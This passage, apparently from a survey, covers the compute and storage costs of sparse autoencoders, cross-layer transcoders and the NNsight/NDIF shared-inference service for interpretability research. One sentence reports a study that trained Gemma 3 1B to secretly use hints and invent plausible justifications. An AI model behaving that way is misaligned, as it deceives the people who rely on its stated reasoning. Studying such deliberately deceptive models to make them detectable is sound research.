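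These downloads let small groups study whole models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether the labels that language models give to features hold up across languages and rewordings, using an SAE at every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Storing the residual stream at all 62 layers for 8 billion tokens, at the 2024 release's precision, would have taken more than 10 petabytes. *HalluSAE* (2026), which studied how to detect a model's false statements, used the 2024 SAEs at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It needed eight GPUs and loaded the SAEs one layer at a time to save memory. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analysed SAEs for six models from three suites, all already on Neuronpedia.

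### Research follows the released SAEs

The same convenience steers researchers towards models that have SAEs. *Many Are My Names* (August 2026), a study of the personas a chat model can adopt, used Gemma 3 4B although Gemma 4 was already available. It describes Gemma 3 4B as one of the most modern models with official SAEs.

Which layers researchers can study also depends on which SAEs were released. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, at low and high settings for the number of active features. They released SAEs at the medium setting, and SAEs with a million features, for only four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. The persona study used the medium setting, which for Gemma 3 4B was available at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. It used only the first three because steering at layer 29 had little effect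 on the output. A researcher who wants to compare neighbouring layers at this setting has to train new SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, notes the same gap.

Researchers also keep using old models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) tested new methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a model more than two years old. Layer 12 is the one with Gemma Scope's full range of dictionary sizes. A new method is easier to judge against a familiar baseline. The study of feature labels used released SAEs to check the tools that practitioners rely on. So some of these researchers might have chosen the same models even with unlimited storage.

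People who download an SAE can't undo the choices its developers made. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B before releasing them. Some of these features were dead, but the company also removed harmful ones, which someone studying harmful behaviour might have wanted most. Other decisions are poorly documented. The Qwen team at Alibaba left unusually large activations out of the training data for its SAE suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026). According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the team did not specify the exact cutoff, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the procedure.

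Some groups train their own SAEs instead. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 features on 500 million activations from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one GPU for each model. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained them for six models, including Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B, but at only one layer of each. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used new SAEs for the 0.6B and 4B versions of Qwen3. Qwen-Scope appeared four months later and covers neither size. A small group can therefore study one layer of a mid-sized model without waiting for someone to release SAEs for it. Complete sets are much harder to train, and the ones for Gemma 3 and Qwen came from the companies that made the models.

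### Larger models get fewer SAEs

Qwen-Scope covers seven models, the largest a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. It has SAEs for every layer, but only for the residual stream, so it is less useful than Gemma Scope 2 for separating the contributions of attention from those of the MLPs.

Beyond that size, coverage is much thinner. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced an SAE for a model twice as large, which Neuronpedia lists at layer 50 of 80. In 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One is for general reasoning and the other for mathematics, and Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* page labels both files as layer 37.

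Goodfire trained them with its own inference engine and training infrastructure. As Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* explains, most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run, so the company also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Those researchers can read about the features, but they would need access to hardware that can run all 671 billion parameters to test a new prompt or steer the model.

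## Cross-layer transcoders: the computing cost of tracing circuits

Circuit tracing is an attempt to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer by showing how features in early layers produce those in later layers. A sparse autoencoder can't show this because it only identifies the features active at one point in the model. The best-known version of circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers every layer at once. The size of a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers.

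### From a prompt to a graph

An ordinary transcoder approximates a single MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed how to trace circuits with transcoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Neighbouring layers often contain near-copies of the same feature, and a CLT can replace them with one feature that writes to many layers. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

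One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The tracing goes like this:

1. Train a CLT on a large body of text, then substitute its predictions for the outputs of the MLPs. The substitute is imperfect. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT led to the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which left out tokens that were easy to predict.
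2. For the prompt under study, add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the prediction, as a fixed error term. Then freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token takes from every other token, at their values in the original run. Freeze the normalisation factors too. The output now matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
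3. Run a backward pass from each active feature to find out how strongly everything before it pushed it up or down. These influences are the edges of the graph.
4. Remove the features and edges that matter least to the answer. The default settings leave about a tenth of the features and a five-hundredth of the edges, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

In symbols, a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ influences a target feature $t$ by

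$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. For the acronym, the pruned graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a D in the right position, "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G, and all three lead to "DAG". Researchers then check the graph by suppressing some of these features in the real model.

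Computing a full graph takes about one backward pass per active feature. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token on average, so a 20-token prompt needs around 4,700 passes. To save time, they sometimes start at the answer and follow only the most influential features.

Freezing attention keeps the arithmetic simple, but the graph then can't show why one token attended to another. Haiku correctly chose B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks B as the correct answer, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless".

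### Why the cost grows with the square of the depth

In a model with $L$ layers, the features of the first layer need $L$ decoder matrices, one for every MLP output that they help predict. The second layer's features need $L-1$, and the last layer's need one, which makes $L(L+1)/2$ in total. Each layer also needs an encoder matrix to turn activations into features. With $F$ features per layer and vectors of width $d$, the number of parameters is

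$$P = \left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) F\,d.$$

Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. A CLT with 65,536 features per layer has 16 encoders and 136 decoders, each with 134 million parameters. The CLT therefore has about 20 billion parameters, while the model it explains has about one billion. The table applies the same number of features per layer to larger models.

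| Model | Layers | Width | Separate transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 4.3 billion | 20 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 20 billion | 222 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 44 billion | 710 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 271 billion | 8.7 trillion |

Training a CLT takes several times as much memory as storing it. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind found that the parameters can be 16-bit numbers, but that Adam, the usual training algorithm, generally needs 32 bits for each of the two running averages it keeps per parameter. With 16-bit gradients, the total is 12 bytes per parameter. The Llama 3.2 1B CLT would need 245 gigabytes, or at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 1,300 such GPUs.

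### Anthropic's estimates

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest was trained on about 16 billion tokens, and its predictions of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues used it to trace the circuits in their study of Haiku. Anthropic has not published Haiku's depth or width, so outsiders can't work out how large the CLT was or how much compute it took to train.

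Anthropic did publish estimates for two open models, to help others plan:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The estimates roughly follow a standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. At \$3 per GPU-hour, the CLT for the 2B model would cost about \$600 and the one for the 9B model about \$11,500. An academic group could pay for either, though perhaps not for the many trial runs that usually come before a good run.

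By the same rule, training the much larger 8.7-trillion-parameter CLT in the first table on 3 billion tokens would take roughly 88,000 GPU-hours, or \$265,000. A frontier company could easily afford this. A university might cover it with a large grant but still be unable to get 1,300 connected GPUs at once.

Separate transcoders need much less compute for the same number of features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates that a set for all 28 layers of a 7.6-billion-parameter model, with 32,000 features per layer and 380 million tokens, takes $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations. By the formula above, a CLT would take about six times as many. But Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs fewer features to explain the model equally well, and that it did at least as well as separate transcoders for the same compute. In the joint report, CLTs also did better on GPT-2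 and Llama 3.2 1B, even at equal numbers of parameters, although separate transcoders were "not dramatically worse".

### How many features are enough?

All these estimates take the number of features as given. The best-known evidence on how many a large model needs comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream at a single layer five-sixths of the way through the model. As mentioned earlier, this SAE's reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions much worse.

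Across many smaller SAEs, Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error $E$ followed

$$E = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Their plot runs from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. At a hundred-thousandth, the formula gives an error of 0.24. Ten times as much compute reduces the part above 0.09 by only 18%, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much. If the trend held all the way to $C = 1$, an SAE for one layer that cost as much as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15.

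Low error is not the goal in itself, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it is a good way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. Each token takes more compute in a larger dictionary, so doubling the number of features roughly triples the total compute. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error. These results are for SAEs, so it's a guess that CLTs behave similarly. If they do, the first table understates the compute needed for large models, because it lists no more features per layer for a 405-billion-parameter model than for a one-billion-parameter model.

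### Training a CLT on eight GPUs

Anthropic has not released its training code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training CLTs, which they tested on Llama 3.2 1B with the 20-billion-parameter design above. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one server with eight H100 GPUs, or about \$400 at the same price as before.

A CLT needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP, so storage becomes a problem even for a small model. CLT-Forge can recompute the activations during training or save them in a cache. Let $g$ be the time it takes to generate and save the cache, $r$ the time to recompute the activations for one pass over the data, and $c$ the time to read them from disk. Caching is faster if the number of passes $n$ satisfies

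$$g + nc < nr, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{g}{r-c}.$$

Suppose that generating the cache takes 90 minutes, and that each pass then takes 15 minutes to read from it, compared with 60 minutes to recompute. Caching breaks even at two passes and is faster from the third. Draye and colleagues plot the break-even point as a set of curves, because it depends on how many workers generate the cache in parallel. With four workers in this made-up example, caching would be faster from the first pass. The extra workers shorten the wait but don't reduce GPU-hours, since they also need GPUs.

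To shrink the cache, CLT-Forge stores each number as an 8-bit integer, with a scale factor for each layer, and then compresses the files. Draye and colleagues report that this makes the data up to 3.6 times smaller and cut the cache for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. These figures don't quite agree, since 20 divided by 3.6 is 5.6. The joint report's figure of 130 terabytes per billion tokens for the same model would also put the uncompressed cache at 39 terabytes, not 20. Even so, the compressed data would fit on the disks of one well-equipped server.

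Storing the activations in 8 bits introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error, so the CLT trains on slightly wrong inputs and targets. CLT-Forge's CLTs still explained 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which Draye and colleagues say is similar to other implementations.

Some teams may not need to cache activations. Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled data gave significantly worse results, but in the joint report, skipping the shuffle made training less stable and had little effect on the final CLT. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, therefore computes activations during training and doesn't shuffle them. The disagreement matters for small groups because shuffling is one of the main reasons to store activations.

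The CLT must also fit on the GPUs. Data parallelism would need a full copy on each one, and a copy takes up 245 gigabytes, three times what an H100 holds. Draye and colleagues followed Anthropic in using feature sharding, which divides the features among the GPUs. All eight GPUs receive the same tokens. Each one computes the activations of its 8,192 features per layer and their contributions to every MLP output, and the contributions are then summed across GPUs.

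This addition takes a lot of communication between GPUs. For a batch of 4,096 tokens, the predictions for all 16 layers come to 268 megabytes at two bytes per number, and every GPU takes part in the sum. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in a model with L layers, a CLT needs L times the network bandwidth of an ordinary transcoder that does the same arithmetic per GPU. The connections inside one server are fast enough, but once a CLT spans several servers, the network can slow training badly.

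EleutherAI's library avoids most of this traffic by having each GPU predict a slice of every MLP output. The GPUs then only need to share which features are active and how strongly. With 100 active features per token, at six bytes each, they share about 2.5 megabytes per batch. In a test on four GPUs, this method reached 48% of the theoretical speed, compared with 40% for feature sharding.

A standard matrix multiplication processes all 65,536 features of a layer, though the vast majority are zero. CLT-Forge can reduce the arithmetic with sparse decoding, which looks up and adds only the decoder vectors of the active features. At this dictionary width, sparse decoding becomes faster once fewer than about 100 features are active, which happened a third of the way through the Llama run. At that threshold, it does hundreds of times less arithmetic than the standard multiplication but takes just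 as long, because fetching scattered vectors from memory is slow and GPUs are very fast at dense multiplication.

The Llama run took 17 hours, but eight H100s at half their peak speed would need less than three, even without sparse decoding, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Draye and colleagues don't explain the difference, but moving data is a likely cause. If so, better engineering could make CLTs several times faster to train without any change to the method.

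### Open CLTs stop at around two billion parameters

The computation needed to train CLTs quickly becomes a problem as models grow. For Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained full CLTs only for the 270M and 1B versions of Gemma 3, and used single-layer transcoders for the larger ones. They trained the CLTs with sparse arithmetic, which made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and spread the decoders over many chips. They also started each CLT from trained single-layer transcoders, leaving out features that duplicated ones from earlier layers. These methods don't change the number of parameters, which still grows with the square of the number of layers.

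Other open CLTs are not much larger. The company BluelightAI describes its CLTs for Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B in *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released one for Gemma 2 2B, which seems to be the largest model with an open CLT. Gemma 3 27B has the most complete set of single-layer transcoders. The developer KokosDev has published *Qwen2.5-32B Circuit-Level Transcoders (CLT)* for a slightly larger model, but these are also single-layer, despite the abbreviation. They have only 12,288 features per layer, which is fewer than the number of neurons in each of the model's MLPs.

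Researchers without GPUs can still trace circuits in these models. Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic wrote circuit-tracer, an open library that computes graphs from either kind of transcoder. It first supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1B Llama model, and later Qwen3 4B. Neuronpedia runs it as a free service, and people had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report. According to the report, though, the behaviours people find in small models tend to be less interesting than the ones in Haiku.

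As with SAEs, what researchers study depends on which tools are available. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to secretly use hints to answer questions and then invent a plausible justification. They examined it with DeepMind's CLTs, which exist for only one other size of the model. Compute also limited *Chessformer* (2026), a study of chess-playing transformers that includes a CLT covering only two layers. The researchers chose those layers partly because they lacked the compute for more, and partly because early tests suggested that those two were the easiest to interpret.

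### When a CLT takes a shortcut

A more serious objection, which Ameisen and colleagues raised themselves, is that a CLT can predict every MLP output correctly and still misrepresent how the model computes it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT's graph omits this interaction.

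*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a model whose workings are fully known. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second computes whether both are true. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features had become a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, although removing the second layer's neuron from the real network destroys the answer. Separate transcoders recovered both steps.

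The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little to the penalty when a feature already active in the first layer also writes to later layers. Writing equally strongly to $N$ layers multiplies the quantity the penalty depends on by about $\sqrt{N}$, whereas using $N$ separate features instead of one multiplies the penalty by about $N$.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, a CLT's first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders without cross-layer connections had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers studied how the model predicts the word "sell" in the text of a common software licence. The CLT suggested that the model had memorised the text. Separate transcoders showed general grammatical features for lists of verbs contributing to the prediction,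 and suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". Nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, though, so the model may still have memorised the common licence.

Anthropic's main defence is to test each graph on the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. That makes a graph a good source of hypotheses. But the match between the model and its substitute got much worse over several layers, and larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly less faithful, so more compute alone may not solve the problem.

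The fault isn't unique to CLTs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained ordinary transcoders to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one data point appeared often enough in the training data, the transcoder memorised it, although the layer had not. Olah argues that having to match the model after every layer limits how far a transcoder can depart from the model's computation. This is less reassuring for a CLT, because its early features can write to every later layer. In this toy case, the memorised feature disappeared when training also penalised the transcoder for responding to small input changes differently from the layer, but Olah calls the results very preliminary.

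The paper on unfaithful circuits suggests a simpler remedy: penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen3, tried a version of this and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. In Llama 3.1 405B, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoders from 8,001 to 620, which would save a lot of compute even if it only partly fixed the shortcuts.

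Researchers may also be able to trace circuits without training transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders and found that about half of the feature activity in late layers came from features that closely match a single MLP neuron. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, around 50 per token, and trained a small correction to the output. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did. Transcoders were much better at picking out specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, and graphs based on Gemma Scope's transcoders accounted for more of the model's behaviour. But the neurons are already part of the model, so a researcher with hardware that can run a 405-billion-parameter model forwards and backwards could make a rough graph of it without first training trillions of parameters.

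## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: sharing large open models

Few university groups can run the largest open models, even when SAEs for them are free to download. Researchers at Northeastern University have built two tools to help. NNsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on a supercomputer and runs NNsight experiments on them.

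### Tools for a researcher's own machine

Plain hooks work on any PyTorch model, but model families name and arrange their modules differently, so researchers have to adapt their hook code to each family. TransformerLens, a library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, avoids this by converting language models to its own standard format, with the same named hook points for every model. The nnterp library, a thin layer on top of NNsight, keeps each model's original code and only gives the modules common names.

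Speed gives little reason to prefer one library over another. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compared TransformerLens, NNsight and two similar libraries on Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, probably because it converts the model to its own format, while the others took 4.5 to 6 seconds. Once the model was loaded, all four took about a third of a second to patch activations for 32 prompts.

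To run a model locally, researchers need to fit all of it on GPUs they control, whichever library they use, and the software may fail when the model needs several GPUs. In the first version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues left out TransformerLens's timing results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because the library then had a problem with multi-GPU processing.

Cost is the other obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B needs two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, which cost about \$35,000 a month at \$3 per GPU-hour. Most of that money would pay for idle hardware. Patching 32 prompts on Llama 3.1 70B takes about two seconds on a good server, so a researcher who thinks about each result for ten minutes uses the GPUs less than 1% of the time. Many researchers could share one copy of the model with little effect on each other's work.

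### Recording an experiment as a graph

To share a loaded model, researchers need a way to send experiments to it. Anthropic's Garçon accepted any Python function, which is too risky when strangers share a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy of the model. They designed NNsight to send an intervention graph instead, which lists the operations in an experiment and the places where they connect to the model.

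One of their examples is a small patching experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. In simplified form:

```
prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[5]
    layer.output[1, -7] = layer.output[0, -7]
    answer = model.lm_head.output[1, -1].argmax().save()
```

Both prompts end with the same six tokens, so position −7 is the last token of each landmark's name. The second line inside the block overwrites the Louvre's activation at layer 5 with the Colosseum's. The third line picks the highest-scoring next token for the Louvre prompt. The patch changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", so by layer 5 the residual stream at that one token carries enough information about the landmark to determine the city.

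In the version of NNsight that the paper describes, these lines build the graph, which runs only after the block ends. `layer.output` returns a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder adds a node. In this experiment, one node reads layer 5, one selects the Colosseum's vector, one writes it into the Louvre's position, and a few more are for the answer. Changing `remote=True` to `remote=False` runs the same experiment on the researcher's own computer, so people can debug on a small model and then switch to a large one.

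Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also define the graph formally. Let $V$ be the values that the model computes and $A$ its operations, and let $V'$ and $A'$ be the same for the researcher's code. Two sets of connections join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The "getters" in $\mathcal{G}$ bring the model's values into the experiment, and the "setters" in $\mathcal{S}$ put the experiment's values back into the model. The combined graph can't contain a loop. Layer 10 depends on layer 5, so a researcher can't copy an activation from layer 10 into layer 5 during the same run. That experiment takes two runs, which NNsight can bundle into one request called a session. The activation from the first run then stays on the server between runs.

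### From the laptop to the supercomputer and back

A remote run of the Louvre experiment goes through these steps:

1. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The skeleton has the names and shapes of the modules but no weights, so it fits on any laptop. Some developers make people apply before they can download a model, and the same permission controls who can use it through NDIF.
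2. When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins the queue for that model.
3. One GPU process receives the graph and passes it to the others, since tensor parallelism splits a large model's layers among them. If the experiment reads an activation that is in slices on several GPUs, NDIF assembles the full vector, runs the researcher's operations on it and splits the result up again. The researcher doesn't need to know how NDIF divided the model.
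4. NDIF deletes each intermediate value as soon as no remaining operation needs it. Only values marked with `.save()` go back to the laptop.

The Louvre experiment returns only one token ID. Saving the residual stream at every layer of Llama 3.1 405B would instead return about 4 megabytes per token at two bytes per number, or 4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. NNsight users can avoid such downloads by doing more of the analysis on the server. For example, they can train a probe there and download only the finished probe.

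In Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, volunteers each host some of a model's layers. Researchers run their own code on their own computers, which is safe for everyone else, but to patch an activation they have to download it and send back the changed version. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

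### Many users on one copy

NDIF keeps one researcher's experiment from affecting another's. The hooks for an experiment exist only during its run, so the next user gets the original model. Users can't access the shared parameters directly, so they work with a copy if they need to change them. A request can't contain arbitrary code, because the recorded graph consists of operations that NNsight recognises.

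The system that the paper describes processes users' requests one at a time, each in its own forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to put several users' prompts into one batch and give each experiment access only to its own rows.

The National Deep Inference Fabric's queue was tested with up to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected if requests run one at a time. The requests were light, each with at most 24 words and saving the output of only one layer. If 100 people each sent a two-second patching job to Llama 3.1 70B at the same moment, the last would wait more than three minutes. That wait is tolerable for a single experiment, but it would make an automated search that needs thousands of separate runs painfully slow.

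The main speed test compared NDIF with running NNsight directly on a server with four H100 GPUs. The job was to patch activations for 32 prompts, and the table gives the times in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own server | Setup, NDIF | Patching, own server | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
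| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that NDIF improves the runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but this is true only if the time to load the model counts. The patching itself was 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower through NDIF at every size, because requests and results have to cross the network. Someone who already had the server could load OPT 66B once and save time overall after about 27 runs, or after about 114 with Llama 3.1 70B. The test therefore doesn't show that NDIF is faster for a well-equipped laboratory, and its value is for people who don't have four H100s.

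### NDIF in 2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF, and grants from Open Philanthropy and others have supported some of the people who built it. After the NSF award, the team announced in a post on PyTorch's developer forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, that it would hire engineers to turn the library into a service.

NDIF's hardware is at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The paper and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* name the centre's DeltaAI cluster, while NDIF's *The Fabric* names Delta and its H200 and A40 GPUs. Eight H200s have enough memory for Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF offered to early testers in a pilot programme.

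Access to NDIF is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator in the US. People who don't want to write code can use Workbench, a web app that runs experiments on NDIF's models. NDIF says its purpose is to host the largest open models, but its overview of the service doesn't list the models or give usage figures. The selection can change, so NNsight has a function that reports which models are currently available.

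Anyone can also install the NDIF software on their own servers.

### A European pilot

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did this in 2025, with help from the NDIF team. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week trial with 16 researchers from seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants. The service ran on one server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs.

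Three models filled the server's eight GPUs. GPT-2 small had one, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had two, and a 70-billion-parameter version had five. Models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small occupied a whole one even though its weights take up less than a gigabyte. At two bytes per weight, the weights of all three models would fill about 41% of the server's memory. Running a model takes some memory beyond the weights, but Heithoff and colleagues still considered the unused memory a notable waste. They also had to find out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

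Over the six weeks, use grew to more than 700 requests in one day. The server handled most of them, but models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model split across several GPUs had to access shared parameters. Participants complained that downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Some also wanted to train sparse autoencoders on the server, which the service didn't properly support.

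About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, another third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. These shares could have come from as few as six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much time a shared service saves.

Although participants had access to the 70-billion-parameter model, they used it only occasionally and mostly ran GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model. Either of these smaller models fits on a single good GPU, so much of this work could have been done on a modest machine. This may be because researchers often develop a method on a small model first, and six weeks is not long. But participants also asked for more compact models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, as well as for larger ones.

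Heithoff and colleagues also tried to install NDIF on a university cluster with AMD GPUs. Switching from NVIDIA to AMD took only small changes because PyTorch handles most of the differences. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. For security reasons, the cluster did not allow Docker, the software-packaging tool that NDIF relies on, so the group had to rebuild much of the setup with another tool. The cluster also assigned GPUs for limited periods, while a shared service has to keep its models loaded continuously. Europe's public supercomputers may therefore be less useful for this purpose than their size suggests.

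### From recorded graphs to running code

Recording an experiment makes it harder to debug. The placeholders contain no numbers while the researcher's code is running, so an ordinary `if` statement can't depend on an activation. An error may appear only later, on a remote machine, far from the line that caused it. NNsight could catch some mistakes beforehand by running the experiment on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no data. This check can find a vector of the wrong length, but not a wrong assumption about the values in it.

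Later versions of NNsight dropped the placeholders. According to NNsight's 2026 guide for AI coding agents, the library instead extracts the code inside the block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer, and then receives the real tensor. Ordinary conditions and print statements work, including in remote runs, and error messages point to the researcher's own line of code.

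The new design requires code to read layers in the order in which the model runs them. If the code tries to read layer 5 and then layer 2, the thread waits for layer 2 after the model has already passed it, and the run fails. Open-ended loops over generated tokens cause a worse problem, because NNsight skips any code after the loop and gives only a warning.

Running real Python also weakens one of the paper's arguments for safe sharing, which is that a graph of known operations limits what a request can do. A Python function could in principle do almost anything, so the server now has to restrict the code in some other way.

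NNsight can now also rewrite a module's code so that researchers can read or change the result of each operation inside it, such as the attention calculation before its output matrix. Standard PyTorch hooks can't reach inside a module. According to NNsight's *Releases* (2026), the team rebuilt its support for the vLLM inference engine in December 2025, and that support now works when tensor parallelism splits a model over several GPUs. A group with its own servers can therefore combine NNsight's interventions with a fast engine, though vLLM-Lens, a more specialised tool, has since been compared with NNsight on speed. By November 2026 NNsight had reached version 0.8.4, which also has wrappers for image-generating diffusion models.

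### What a shared service leaves out

NDIF can only host models whose weights its operators can download, which excludes Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's main models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system so that a company could offer it without releasing its models' weights, and encouraged companies to do so.

Even among open models, users depend on what the operators choose to load. A loaded model occupies its GPUs whether or not anyone is using it, so every addition takes capacity from something else. This favours popular models over ones that a single group needs for a single study. Participants in the European pilot wanted to switch models during a session because comparing two models is hard if only one is loaded.

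Shared services are also poorly suited to collecting large sets of activations. At 60 megabytes per second, the speed of the paper's test network, downloading the 100 TiB of activations that DeepMind stored for one site of Gemma 2 9B would take about three weeks. Training an SAE on the server would avoid the download, but the job would hold up everyone else in the queue or need its own GPUs. Shared services work better for experiments that run for seconds and return a few numbers, such as patching, steering and small probes. A group that wants to train an SAE for a very large model still has to run that model itself.

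## Harvesting activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking

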